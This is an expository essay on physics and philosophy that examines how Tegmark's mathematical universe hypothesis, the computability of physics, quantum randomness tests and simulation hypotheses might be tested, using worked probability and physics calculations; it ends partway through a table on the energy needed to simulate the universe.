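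Tegmark uses this to rule out candidates for the structure of our universe. One candidate is classical fields in an infinite spacetime that obeys special relativity, with no starting conditions. Because nothing picks out one history, the structure contains every solution of the equations. Most are disordered, so almost all the observers in them are Boltzmann brains. We could reject this structure even without knowing about quantum mechanics. Tegmark rejects general relativity without inflation for the same reason, because a typical big bang would then be disordered. Inflation makes a typical region smooth, and he thinks a structure that includes it may fit what we see.

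Suppose a structure has a million Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer. The probability that a typical observer will still be having orderly experiences a minute from now is then about one in a million. If that probability is close to 1 in a rival structure, one more orderly minute favours the rival by a factor of about a million. But a Boltzmann brain might also remember the orderly minute, so this argument, like the one about the woman's kitchen, works better as a reduction to absurdity.

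Tegmark's method lets us rule out structures as the one we live in, but if the ensemble claim is true, the rejected structures still exist, and so do their Boltzmann brains. Simplicity weights may make this problem worse, because classical fields with no starting conditions are quite easy to describe. If their structure took 100 fewer bits to describe than ours, it would have about 10³⁰ times the weight. A defender of the ensemble claim needs a measure that keeps these brains rare, and nobody has shown that simplicity weights do.

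The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga made a similar objection in the comments that Astral Codex Ten collected. Few universes allow life to evolve, he argues, but brains can form by chance in a great many, so a typical observer's experiences should be a jumble. Alexander answers with figures he calls "extremely made up". A universe like ours might produce one Boltzmann brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years, while one universe in 10²²⁹ might have constants that allow life, and each of these might have 10¹⁰ ordinary observers. If we count only the first 10¹⁰ years of each universe, ordinary observers outnumber the brains by about 10²⁷¹ to 1. This result depends on when we stop counting, because on the same figures the brains would be in the majority if we counted more than about 10²⁸¹ years of each universe. Alexander accepts that endless universes have this problem but points out that it arises even if only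 one universe exists.

### Dark energy, dark matter and neutrinos

In *Shut up and calculate*, Tegmark proposes a more practical test. Physicists could calculate how often observers in a multiverse would measure each value of some quantity. If the value we measure were highly atypical, he says, this would rule out the multiverse and with it the mathematical universe hypothesis. He suggests starting with dark energy, dark matter and neutrinos, because they affect how galaxies form, which we understand much better than how life began.

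The best-known example is dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Simple estimates from quantum theory give a density about 10¹²⁰ times too large. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that if the density were more than a few hundred times that of matter today, matter would have spread out too quickly for galaxies to form. If the density varies from region to region, observers should therefore find a value below this limit, but probably not far below it. In 1998 Weinberg and two colleagues calculated that 5% to 12% of observers would find a value as small as the one astronomers were beginning to measure, so our value is low, but not absurdly low. Aaronson objects that Weinberg didn't need a multiverse, because he could have said that he knew no reason for the density to be zero and that it had to be small enough for galaxies to exist.

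In 2006, Tegmark and three colleagues studied dark matter, assuming that it consists of axions, hypothetical particles whose density could vary by chance from one region to another. They concluded that the density we observe is arguably close to the most likely value for a stable solar system.

Neutrinos are very light particles that move too fast to clump together easily. The heavier they are, the more they slow the growth of galaxies. Tegmark, Vilenkin and Levon Pogosian assumed that heavier neutrinos are more common across the multiverse but leave fewer galaxies and so fewer observers. In a paper published in 2005, they predicted that the masses of the three types would add up to about 1 electronvolt, or eV. (An electron has a mass of about 511,000 eV.)

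In 2007 Tegmark wrote that all three quantities had passed their first tests, though he admitted that the calculations relied on questionable assumptions. Later measurements fit the neutrino prediction poorly. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, combined its data with measurements of the oldest light in the universe. If dark energy has a constant density, the three neutrino masses add up to less than 0.064 eV, with 95% confidence. If dark energy changes with time, for which the same data give some evidence, the limit is about 0.16 eV. Laboratory experiments show that the total must be at least about 0.06 eV. So the total is probably less than a sixth of the predicted value, and perhaps only about a sixteenth.

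How surprising this is depends on the assumptions about the multiverse. As a rough illustration, if an observer were equally likely to find any total up to 2 eV, the probability of a total below 0.064 eV would be about 3%. If all combinations of three separate masses were equally likely, up to the same total, the probability would be about 0.003%, because all three masses would have to be small. But if the total were equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range, a total of 0.06 eV would not be surprising. The new limits are therefore strong evidence against the assumptions behind the prediction, but not against every multiverse in which neutrino masses vary.

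### What varying constants say about other laws

These tests concern universes with different constants but the same basic equations. Inflation could produce all of them within a single mathematical structure. Someone who believes that only one structure exists can accept such a multiverse, and so can someone who believes that mathematics merely describes it. Success for Weinberg's reasoning therefore doesn't favour the ensemble claim over either view.

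A failure is also hard to interpret, because the laws may fix the neutrino masses so that they don't vary within our structure. Other structures would still have other masses, but weighting them would require a measure over structures, which the neutrino prediction didn't use. A measure that weights structures by simplicity, for example, might favour masses that are easy to specify.

Francisco Soler Gil looks for a prediction about structures themselves. In a footnote to *Physics from scratch*, which he co-wrote, Bernal and colleagues report his view that most universes like ours would have "almost constants", which vary slightly from place to place. Physicists haven't found any such variation, so our universe seems untypical. Tegmark could answer that a universe with varying constants takes more bits to describe and so has less weight. He could also say that even tiny variations would prevent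 life, but Soler Gil asks whether the hypothesis would then be testable at all.

Tegmark has suggested a test that does concern different laws. The ensemble claim would gain support if physicists found that our equations allow life for a narrow range of constants, while nearly all other equations don't allow it for any. A post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, describes this as Tegmark's strongest argument for the claim. If one set of laws in 1,000 allowed life, the probability of any life would be 0.001 if only one set were real, chosen without regard to life, and 1 if all were real. Aaronson is unpersuaded, partly because the result may depend on what we count as a small change to the laws or as an intelligent observer. Physicists would also have to work out whether life could exist under laws very unlike ours, which is difficult because they can barely work this out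 for our own laws.

### The ensemble claim as an answer to fine-tuning

Many physicists think that life would be impossible if certain physical constants had been slightly different. Some philosophers take this fine-tuning as evidence for God, and others as evidence for a multiverse. Alexander revived Tegmark's version of the multiverse answer in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. If all mathematical structures exist, some allow life, and observers can find themselves only in those. He adds that giving simpler structures more weight explains why the laws of physics are simple enough for us to understand, since most observers would then live in nearly the simplest universes that can contain them.

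Bentham's Bulldog objects that the weights are an ad hoc addition, which makes the theory less simple than it looks. Alexander replies that every theory with infinitely many universes needs weights of some kind. That justifies using weights, but not choosing ones that favour simple structures, and his explanation of why we can understand the laws depends on that choice. He admits that he doesn't know how to define simplicity without first choosing a programming language. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) describes the same difficulty for the inflationary multiverse. We can't say how likely our universe is in the way that we can work out the odds of a royal flush, where we know what is in the pack.

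The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a different problem in 1987. Someone who walks into a casino and sees a double six would be mistaken to conclude that the dice have been rolled many times that evening, because earlier rolls don't make a double six more likely on this roll. In the same way, the existence of other universes doesn't seem to make it more likely that this one allows life.

The ensemble claim has a better answer to this than inflation does. A structure can't have different laws and still be the same structure, so ours could not have turned out lifeless. The uncertainty is over whether it physically exists. If all structures exist, ours certainly does, but if only one exists, that one could easily have been a different structure. But this answer has little to do with fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, finding ourselves in any structure would favour the ensemble claim, even if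 life were possible there whatever the constants were.

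## Testing whether the universe is computable

Weights that favour simple structures work only for structures with finite descriptions. Tegmark proposes a restriction under which every structure would have such a description. According to his Computable Universe Hypothesis, all the relations that define our universe's structure can be computed by programs that always halt. The two-element group meets this condition, because a program can look up each sum in a four-line table. The whole numbers with addition also meet it. No table could hold every sum, but column addition works for any two numbers and always finishes.

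Unlike the identity claim, this hypothesis says something definite about which structure the universe has, so observations might bear on it.

### Programs that never halt

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose there were such a program, H. You could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, halts if H predicts that D will run for ever, and runs for ever if H predicts that D will halt, so H would be wrong either way. Wolpert used the same trick against Laplace's intellect.

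Kurt Gödel had published his incompleteness theorem five years earlier, but a version of it follows quickly from Turing's result. Suppose a program can list a theory's axioms, and the theory proves every truth about which programs halt and no falsehoods. To find out whether a program halts, you could go through the theory's proofs until you reached one showing that it halts or that it doesn't. This would solve the halting problem, so any theory with axioms a program can list must leave some of these truths unproved if it proves no falsehoods. Gödel also showed that a consistent theory with axioms a program can list cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic.

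Tegmark had long wondered whether Gödel's theorem refutes the claim that the universe is a mathematical structure. A structure could include the relation "program number n halts", which no program can compute for every n. He suspects such relations are not properly defined, and his computable universe hypothesis excludes them. Most mathematicians would say this relation is well defined, because each program either halts or doesn't.

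His own example concerns twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. A program could check whether there is a pair above n by searching upwards from n, but it would never halt if there were none. In 2007 nobody knew whether the pairs ran out. The example is weaker than it looks, because a halting program exists either way, even if nobody knows which one it is. If the pairs never run out, a program that always prints "yes" is right. If they do run out, the right program prints "yes" up to a certain number and "no" after it.

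### Describing a history without running it

Tegmark counts a universe as computable if programs can work out the relations in its finished structure. If a planet moves in a perfect circle, for example, you can calculate where it will be at noon on any date without going through the days in between. People often picture a computer working out the universe moment by moment instead, as in Schmidhuber's proposal that universes correspond to running programs.

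He separates the steps of a computation from the passage of time for two reasons. General relativity has no single, natural clock for the whole universe that could match the computer's steps, and a computer could simply store the entire four-dimensional history. He thinks a complete description of our universe, along with many parallel ones, might fit on a memory stick, and finds it absurd that the stick's existence could make those universes any more real.

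### The continuum

Tegmark admits that virtually every successful theory in physics violates his hypothesis. These theories use real numbers for positions, field strengths and quantum states. A typical real number has no finite description, so a program could never finish reading one. Even when a number has a finite description, a program calculating its digits may never be able to determine whether it is exactly zero. However many zeros the program has found after the decimal point, the next digit may be a 1.

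He answers that physicists have never measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, or about 50 bits. No experimental result so far depends on a true continuum, or on nature computing something uncomputable. This is a fair defence, but it also shows how hard the question is to test. An experiment might rule out a grid of points with a particular spacing, but a defender can always propose a finer one.

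Physicists would still need a computable theory to replace the present ones. One option is to use only algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as x² = 2. A program can add and multiply these numbers exactly, and can always tell whether two of them are equal. Calculus is a problem, however, because physicists rely on areas under curves to solve their equations, and the area under an algebraic curve isn't always algebraic. For example, the area under y = 1/x is a logarithm.

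The other option is to give up the continuum and recover it as an approximation. Physicists already treat water and air as continuous, although both consist of molecules. But discrete structure can also arise from something continuous. Continuous quantum fields can form a crystal of separate atoms. On a larger scale the crystal looks continuous, and its vibrations again behave like separate particles. Tegmark suggests that there may be several such layers, so finding a discrete one wouldn't tell us whether the most fundamental layer is discrete or continuous.

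### Three views of quantum chance

Randomness offers a sharper test. On the standard view, nothing determines the result of a quantum measurement in advance. Tegmark writes that a convincing demonstration of "true randomness in the laws of physics" would refute the identity claim. He reasons that a structure can't start in one state and then change randomly, because all its relations are fixed.

He explains the appearance of chance with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result happens to some version of the observer. If she makes 20 measurements, each with two equally likely results, the structure contains about a million versions of her, one for each string of 20 bits. Most versions see a string that looks random, but a very short program can list all the strings.

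Schmidhuber expects a short program to produce the actual results. He predicts that apparently random quantum events, such as the decay of an atom, are pseudorandom, like the numbers a computer uses to shuffle cards in a game. If he is right, physicists might one day find the program. Suppose it correctly predicted the next 1,000 results of a device that seemed to behave like a fair coin. These results would have a probability of 1 on his hypothesis and 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ if they were due to chance, so they would be overwhelming evidence for his hypothesis.

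No such experiment could distinguish many worlds from real chance, because an observer should expect the same patternless results on both views. The results alone therefore couldn't provide the demonstration Tegmark has in mind. Even that demonstration might not refute the identity claim, because a history that follows no rule is still a mathematical structure. To refute it, real chance would have to be something more than the absence of a pattern, and no record would show that extra element.

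### What a finite string can show

Finite data can never prove that a source is uncomputable. If a device produces the bits 01101, so does the program "print 01101", and we can write a program like this for any finite string. No finite number of bits determines whether an infinite sequence is computable either, since an uncomputable sequence remains uncomputable if we put a billion new bits at the front.

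Statistical tests have the same problem. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, imagine a box that outputs the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. The digits would pass all the standard tests of randomness, but a fairly short program produces them.

Data can, however, make a particular program improbable. Suppose you suspect that a device uses a certain software generator, which starts from a secret seed of 32 bits. The generator has 2³² possible outputs, or about 4.3 billion, so you can try every seed and compare the results with the first 100 bits from the device. If none of them match, your suspicion was wrong. If the bits came from a fair coin, the probability of an accidental match would be at most

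2³² ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 3 in 10²¹.

Ruling out every program up to a given length is harder. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others never print anything, and Turing proved that no general method can tell them apart.

### Comparing quantum and software bits

In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) looked for indirect signs of uncomputability. They collected ten strings of 2³² bits from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices, the commercial Quantis and one belonging to a group in Vienna, which sent photons towards a half-silvered mirror and recorded which way each one went. The other three were the programs Maple and Mathematica and the digits of π.

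They ran five tests. One measured how unevenly short patterns of bits occurred. Another treated each string as a walk, going up a step for every 1 and down a step for every 0, and measured the distance between the highest and lowest points. The others looked for repetition, estimated the entropy, and used the bits to test whether numbers are prime. The table gives the average results for the first two.

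| Source | Unevenness of short patterns | Range of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | 60,210 | 125,300 |
| Mathematica | 41,870 | 96,450 |
| π | 40,220 | 82,120 |
| Quantis | 207,200 | 211,300 |
| Vienna | 337,100 | 152,900 |

The quantum and computable sources differed significantly in unevenness, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sources really behaved alike.) But these differences are poor evidence of uncomputability, because the quantum bits were less like fair coin tosses than the software bits were. A fair coin would give an average range of about 105,000, roughly half of Quantis's average. A tiny excess of 0s or 1s would be enough to explain Quantis's larger range. The two quantum devices also differed significantly from each other in unevenness. Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence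 of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, note that researchers have suggested that bias in the devices causes such unevenness.

The prime-number test is more relevant. To test whether a number n is prime, you pick a smaller number and do a quick calculation with it. If n isn't prime, at least half of the possible picks will show that it isn't. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that the method becomes infallible if the picks come from a long enough incompressible string, meaning one that no program much shorter than the string can produce. Incompressible bits might therefore do better at this task than software bits. In the 2010 experiment, they did not, and the entropy test found no significant differences either.

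Abbott and colleagues tried four versions of the prime-number test on bits from a superconducting quantum circuit, with 80 strings of about 67 million bits from each source. In one version, the quantum bits needed fewer picks than most of the software bits to identify 246,683 composite numbers that are hard to tell from primes. They then swapped all the 0s and 1s, which can't affect whether a sequence is computable. The quantum bits did worse than the software bits after the swap, so the advantage had come from a slight bias in the device. Two other versions showed no differences, and the results of the fourth were ambiguous. Kavulich and colleagues used strings 25 times as long, from two other quantum devices, and the quantum bits again showed no clear advantage.

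Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues report the first success in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023). They counted "liars", stretches of bits that fail to reveal that a number isn't prime. For the number 9, their quantum strings averaged 536 liars, while strings from two software generators averaged 266 and 260. Over all the numbers they tested, the difference between the quantum device and each generator had a p-value of 0.0047.

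More liars is a strange sign of better randomness, since by Chaitin and Schwartz's theorem a sufficiently incompressible string is never a liar. Agüero Trejo and colleagues attribute the result to a greater variety of patterns in the quantum strings. Working through the case of 9 suggests a simpler explanation. The test turns each block of three bits into one pick, and the only blocks that fail to expose 9 are 000 and 111. A liar is a row of 13 such blocks. With fair bits, the probability that a block is 000 or 111 is 0.25. If 57% of the bits were 0s, it would be

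0.57³ + 0.43³ ≈ 0.265,

and liars would be about (0.265 ÷ 0.25)¹³ ≈ 2.1 times as common. The device misread its three states 5%, 12% and 22% of the time, which could easily unbalance the bits. Swapping 0s and 1s wouldn't reveal the problem here, because 000 and 111 would simply change places. The experiment probably detected an imperfect device rather than an uncomputable one.

The theoretical case is stronger than these tests, but it needs an extra assumption. Quantum theory implies that an ideal device will produce an uncomputable sequence with probability 1. *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* points out that this doesn't prove the sequence is uncomputable, just as a fair coin could in principle land heads for ever. Agüero Trejo and colleagues do prove it, by assuming that any quantity whose repeated measurements give a computable sequence must have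 had definite values beforehand. A version of the Kochen–Specker theorem then rules out such values for their device, provided that a definite value doesn't depend on what else the physicist measures. Schmidhuber could reply that a program fixes each result in a way that does depend on the other measurements.

### Computable boxes that would allow signalling

Another argument uses Bell experiments, in which physicists measure entangled particles at two distant places. We can think of each place as a box that takes in one bit and gives out another. Alice chooses the input x for her box and Bob chooses y for his. When x and y are both 1, the boxes win the round if their outputs differ. Otherwise, they win if their outputs match. If neither output depends on the distant input, the boxes can win at most 75% of the time on average. With entangled particles, they win about 85% of the time, but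 Alice and Bob still can't use them to send messages.

Suppose a rule, rather than chance, determines the outputs. For Alice and Bob to win so often, at least one person's output must depend on the other's input. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the rule is computable, Alice can send Bob a message.

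1. Alice and Bob agree on a limit to how long the rule takes to compute.
2. In some rounds they use inputs agreed in advance. Bob lists the programs that run within the limit and adopts the first one that fits all the outputs so far.
3. In the other rounds Alice's input is a bit of her message. Bob picks an input for which, according to his program, his output will reveal hers.
4. They switch between the two kinds of round according to a schedule that is computable, but too complex for any program within the limit to predict.

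After finitely many mistakes, Bob has a program that predicts his box correctly, although he can never be sure when. If the boxes are far enough apart, the message arrives faster than light could carry it. So if faster-than-light signalling is impossible, the rule must be uncomputable or slower to compute than the agreed limit.

Bendersky and colleagues defend the limit by citing a physical bound on how many operations per second a system of a given mass can perform. This is reasonable for a mechanism inside the boxes. But if a program produces the whole universe, it also produces Alice, Bob and their computers, and physical limits within the universe need not apply to its speed. Alice and Bob may then be unable to compute a schedule complex enough for the method to work. Schmidhuber can therefore keep his program, but he must accept that their choices are part of the same computation as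 the outputs. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) similarly shows that, for some entangled states, incompressible inputs lead to uncomputable outputs if signalling is impossible. But this doesn't establish whether anyone's inputs are incompressible.

The theorem is less of a problem for Tegmark because it applies to universes with one history. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outputs occur in each round, so no rule gives a single output.

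### Undecidability and the simulated universe

According to Svozil, Gödel did not think his results mattered for physics, or at least not for quantum physics. John Wheeler said that when he asked Gödel about a connection between the results and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, Gödel threw him out of his office. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that Gödel's results bear on physics so closely that they rule out a simulated universe. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

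1. If the universe were a simulation, an algorithm would produce everything in it.
2. This algorithm would correspond to a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic and has axioms a program can list.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the theory can express some truths that it cannot prove.
4. Some of these truths are physical facts, such as facts about the microscopic states of a black hole.
5. A simulation cannot reproduce facts that its theory cannot prove.

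Therefore the universe is not a simulation.

They support the fourth step with undecidable problems from physics. For example, no program can decide for every quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. They propose adding a "truth predicate" to physics, a further set of axioms that no program could list and that certifies truths that cannot be proved. Since no algorithm could include all of this, they conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

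In a short comment, *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) rejects the fifth step. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Patterns in the game can act as a universal computer, so no program can decide, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But a laptop can run the game, because it only has to count neighbours to work out the next step.

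This objection succeeds, because if the fifth step were true, the same reasoning would show that nobody could run the Game of Life. A computer can produce a pattern's future one step at a time without proving every truth about that future. Redden says the universe would be beyond simulation only if getting from one state to the next required solving an undecidable problem.

Undecidable problems in physics don't show that the universe is uncomputable. The undecidability result about energy gaps concerns infinitely large materials, and in principle a program can calculate the gap for any finite piece to any accuracy. Svozil also explains why undecidability is easy to find in physics. If you can build a universal computer out of a physical system, predicting everything the system will ever do is at least as hard as the halting problem. We have built computers, so we should expect such problems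 even if the universe is computable.

Redden is less convincing when he says that the Church–Turing thesis rules out building a machine that solves the halting problem. In its original form, the thesis concerns what people can calculate by following rules. The claim that no physical process can do more is a separate hypothesis, close to the one in dispute. His objection defeats the argument of Faizal and colleagues but leaves open whether the universe is computable.

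### What either answer would mean for the identity claim

Even if the argument about undecidability had worked, the universe could still be a mathematical structure. Faizal and colleagues define a true sentence of their theory as one that holds in the structure of the whole numbers, so the truths that no algorithm can list are truths about a mathematical structure.

Other evidence that the universe is uncomputable would also leave open whether it is a mathematical structure. The real numbers form a structure in the ordinary mathematical sense, although no program can calculate with all of them exactly. An uncomputable universe would refute the Computable Universe Hypothesis, and Tegmark would lose the finite descriptions that his simplicity weights need. He has also argued that the claim that the universe is a structure may not make sense without the hypothesis, so he would have to give up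 either that argument or the claim. Someone who never accepted the argument could still believe the claim.

Evidence that the universe is computable would give little support to the claim that it is a mathematical structure, because someone who thinks mathematics merely describes the universe can expect computability just as strongly.

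## What simulation hypotheses allow us to test

If our universe is computable, someone in another world could in principle be running it on a computer. Faizal and colleagues tried to rule this out with Gödel's theorem, but a computer can run a world without proving every truth about it. "Simulation hypothesis" covers several claims that call for different evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that we may well be simulated because simulated people may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. His argument doesn't depend on finding traces of the computer. A perfect simulation would leave no traces, but some physicists describe simulations that might, such as ones with a coarse resolution or with programmers who limit the computing they use.

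Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* dismisses the subject as unscientific because there is no objective way to test it. That is true of a perfect simulation, but an experiment could reveal the flaws in an imperfect one. If you think we are equally likely to live in no simulation, a perfect one or a flawed one, and an experiment that would reveal the flaws 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability of a flawed simulation falls from 33% to about 5%, assuming the experiment gives no false positives. The other two possibilities each rise to about 48%.

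| Hypothesis | Confidence before | Probability of finding nothing | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 33% | 1 | 48% |
| Perfect simulation | 33% | 1 | 48% |
| Flawed simulation | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |

Your confidence that we are simulated has fallen from 67% to 52%, although your confidence in a perfect simulation has risen. The odds between a perfect simulation and no simulation are still 1 to 1, and no further experiment will change them.

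### Counting simulated people

Bostrom imagined advanced civilisations that could simulate their own ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this stage, and N the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If every simulation contains as many people as the real history it copies, the fraction of people who are simulated is

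fN ÷ (fN + 1).

If only 1% of civilisations reach this stage but each runs 10,000 simulations, fN is 100 and about 99% of people are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true, but did not claim to know which: almost no civilisations reach this stage, almost none of those that do want to run many simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

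In *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Harris doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate how many simulations there would be, but says that even conservative estimates make it very likely that we are simulated. The exception is if advanced civilisations are unable or unwilling to run simulations. This inference, like Egan's and Stoica's arguments, assumes that you are typical of the people with experiences like yours.

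The astronomer David Kipping reached a lower figure. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* explains that he merged Bostrom's first two options into one hypothesis, on which there are no simulations. If this hypothesis and its rival each start with a probability of 1/2, and the rival implies N simulated worlds for each real one, the probability that we are simulated is

1/2 × N ÷ (N + 1),

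which is always less than 1/2. With 1,000 simulated worlds it is 0.4995. The result is so close to one half mainly because Kipping started with one half. But his version shows what evidence would matter. If people began to run simulations with conscious inhabitants, this would refute the hypothesis that there are none, and the probability that we are simulated would rise to almost 1.

Bostrom bases his premises on what we know about brains, computers and human motives. If we are simulated, the world outside may be quite different. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we should have any prior views about the aims of the people running a simulation, or even assume such people exist, since their computers might have formed by chance. Bostrom's defenders can reply that if we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is sound, so we can still use it to estimate how many simulations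 a world like ours would produce. This reply supports the argument only for simulations run by such worlds.

### A universe on a lattice

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of a universe. To calculate how quarks form protons, they replace space and time with a grid of points a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton). Doubling the grid's width multiplies the computation required by about 32, and halving the spacing between points multiplies it by about 64.

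Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would notice if our universe ran on a cubic grid of this kind, called a lattice. A wave has peaks and troughs, and a lattice needs at least one point for each. If the points are a distance b apart, no wavelength can be shorter than 2b. Shorter wavelengths mean higher energies, so the lattice also limits how much energy a particle can have. For a particle without mass, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) are both 1, the rule is

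sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

where E is the energy and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the components of momentum along the three axes. At low energies this is almost the same as E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃², which treats all directions alike. At high energies the direction matters, because none of the terms on the right can exceed 1. A particle whose momentum points along an axis has only one such term, and its energy can't exceed about 1.76/b. If its momentum points along the cube's diagonal, all three terms can reach 1, and the limit is about 2.63/b. The most energetic particles would therefore favour certain directions, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

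The most energetic particles we know are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. They become much rarer above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. The usual explanation is that protons with more energy than this lose energy by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. The lattice spacing must be less than about 10⁻²⁷ metres, a trillionth of the width of a proton, or the lattice would cut off the particles at a lower energy than astronomers observe. This limit is still tens of millions of times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects to become important for gravity. If the spacing is much smaller than 10⁻²⁷ metres, particles energetic enough to reveal the lattice lose that energy in collisions with the microwave radiation before they reach us.

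Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, whose magnetism seemed slightly stronger than theory predicted. A simple lattice with a spacing of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ metres could have caused the difference. By 2025, physicists had removed the difference with better calculations, which also used lattices.

Light provides a newer limit. On a lattice, high-energy light should travel slightly more slowly than low-energy light. In October 2022 the LHAASO observatory in China recorded an extremely bright burst of gamma rays from about two billion light years away, and in 2024 its scientists reported finding no such delay. If the delay grows with the square of the energy, as it does under the formula above, their result also implies that any lattice spacing is less than about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

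No one has found the cubic pattern. In 2017 the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina reported that cosmic rays above 8 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts arrive more often from one side of the sky than the other. A lattice wouldn't cause this, because a cube looks the same from opposite sides. Magnetic fields in space bend the paths of cosmic rays, which would blur any pattern.

Beane and colleagues admit that only the earliest simulations would be likely to use such a crude lattice. Physicists have already improved their own lattices in ways that hide most of the effects. Beane and colleagues argue that simulators with finite resources must still use some spacing greater than zero, so discovery is always possible in principle. But the spacing could be far too small for any instrument we could build to detect, and the simulators might not use a lattice at all.

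Finding a lattice wouldn't prove that there was a computer either, because space could consist of separate points without anybody having built it that way. A cubic pattern would be strong evidence for a lattice, but it would be evidence for a simulation only to the extent that lattices are more likely in simulated universes than in others. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) includes the simulation hypothesis in its review of possible signs of technology elsewhere.

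### Unread detectors and the mass of a bit

Video games save work by drawing only what a player can see. In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) suppose that a simulated universe does the same, computing a result only when it becomes available to an observer. They propose to test this with the double-slit experiment, in which physicists send particles one at a time through a pair of slits towards a screen. The hits build up into stripes like those a wave would make, unless something, such as a detector, reveals which slit each particle went through.

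In one version of the test, the detectors stay on but the experimenters unplug the cables to the recorder. In another, they save the slit data and the screen data on separate USB drives, then destroy a random half of the slit drives before anyone looks at the screen data. Campbell and colleagues expect stripes whenever the slit data are unavailable. Standard quantum mechanics predicts no stripes in either version, because the stripes disappear once the detector's state depends on the slit, whether or not anybody keeps a record. A third version uses entangled pairs of photons. If it worked as they hope, switching off a detector for one photon of each pair would change the pattern the other photons make, which could allow messages faster than light.

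These are real tests, since the simulation hypothesis and quantum mechanics predict different results, but existing evidence favours quantum mechanics. In 2004 physicists in Vienna heated large carbon molecules so that they gave off light during an interference experiment. The interference stripes faded as the molecules got hotter, even though no one recorded the light. Campbell and colleagues could say that the information in the light still counted as available, but their criterion would then be hard to distinguish from the standard one.

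Supporters funded the new experiments through a 2018 crowdfunding campaign, and researchers at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, took on the work. No result that departs from quantum mechanics is known. Stripes would contradict standard quantum mechanics, but they would fit the old idea that consciousness affects measurement as well as they fit a simulation. Their absence wouldn't rule out a simulation, because the programmers could have built it to follow ordinary quantum mechanics.

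Melvin Vopson, a physicist at the University of Portsmouth, has proposed a different experiment. In 1961 Rolf Landauer had argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Vopson suggested in 2019 that a stored bit has this much energy, and therefore a mass of

m = kT ln 2 ÷ c².

At room temperature, the predicted mass of one bit is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ kilograms. A full one-terabyte drive would be about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms heavier than an empty one, which is too little to measure. In 2022 Vopson therefore proposed looking for the energy released when matter disappears and its information is erased. An electron and its antiparticle, a positron, normally destroy each other and leave two gamma rays of 511,000 electronvolts each. He calculated that each particle carries about 1.5 bits, and that erasing them should produce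 two extra infrared photons with a wavelength of about 50 micrometres. He regards information as a basic ingredient of the universe, and thinks detecting these photons would support the simulation hypothesis.

The main objection is that Landauer's heat comes from the work of erasing a bit, not from energy stored in it. A memory cell can have the same energy whether it holds a 0 or a 1. A single electron also has no temperature of its own to put into the formula. The experiment would be difficult too, because each infrared photon would have only about 0.03 electronvolts, and everything in a room-temperature laboratory emits infrared light of the same wavelength. So far nobody has reported the extra photons. Finding them would show that bits have mass under our laws of physics, which could be true whether or not the universe is a simulation.

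### The energy a simulation would need

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) looks for limits on the simulating computer instead of traces in our world. He first calculates the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, and then the energy needed to write it. He assumes that writing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature, and that the computer is as cold as the cosmic microwave background, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

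| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
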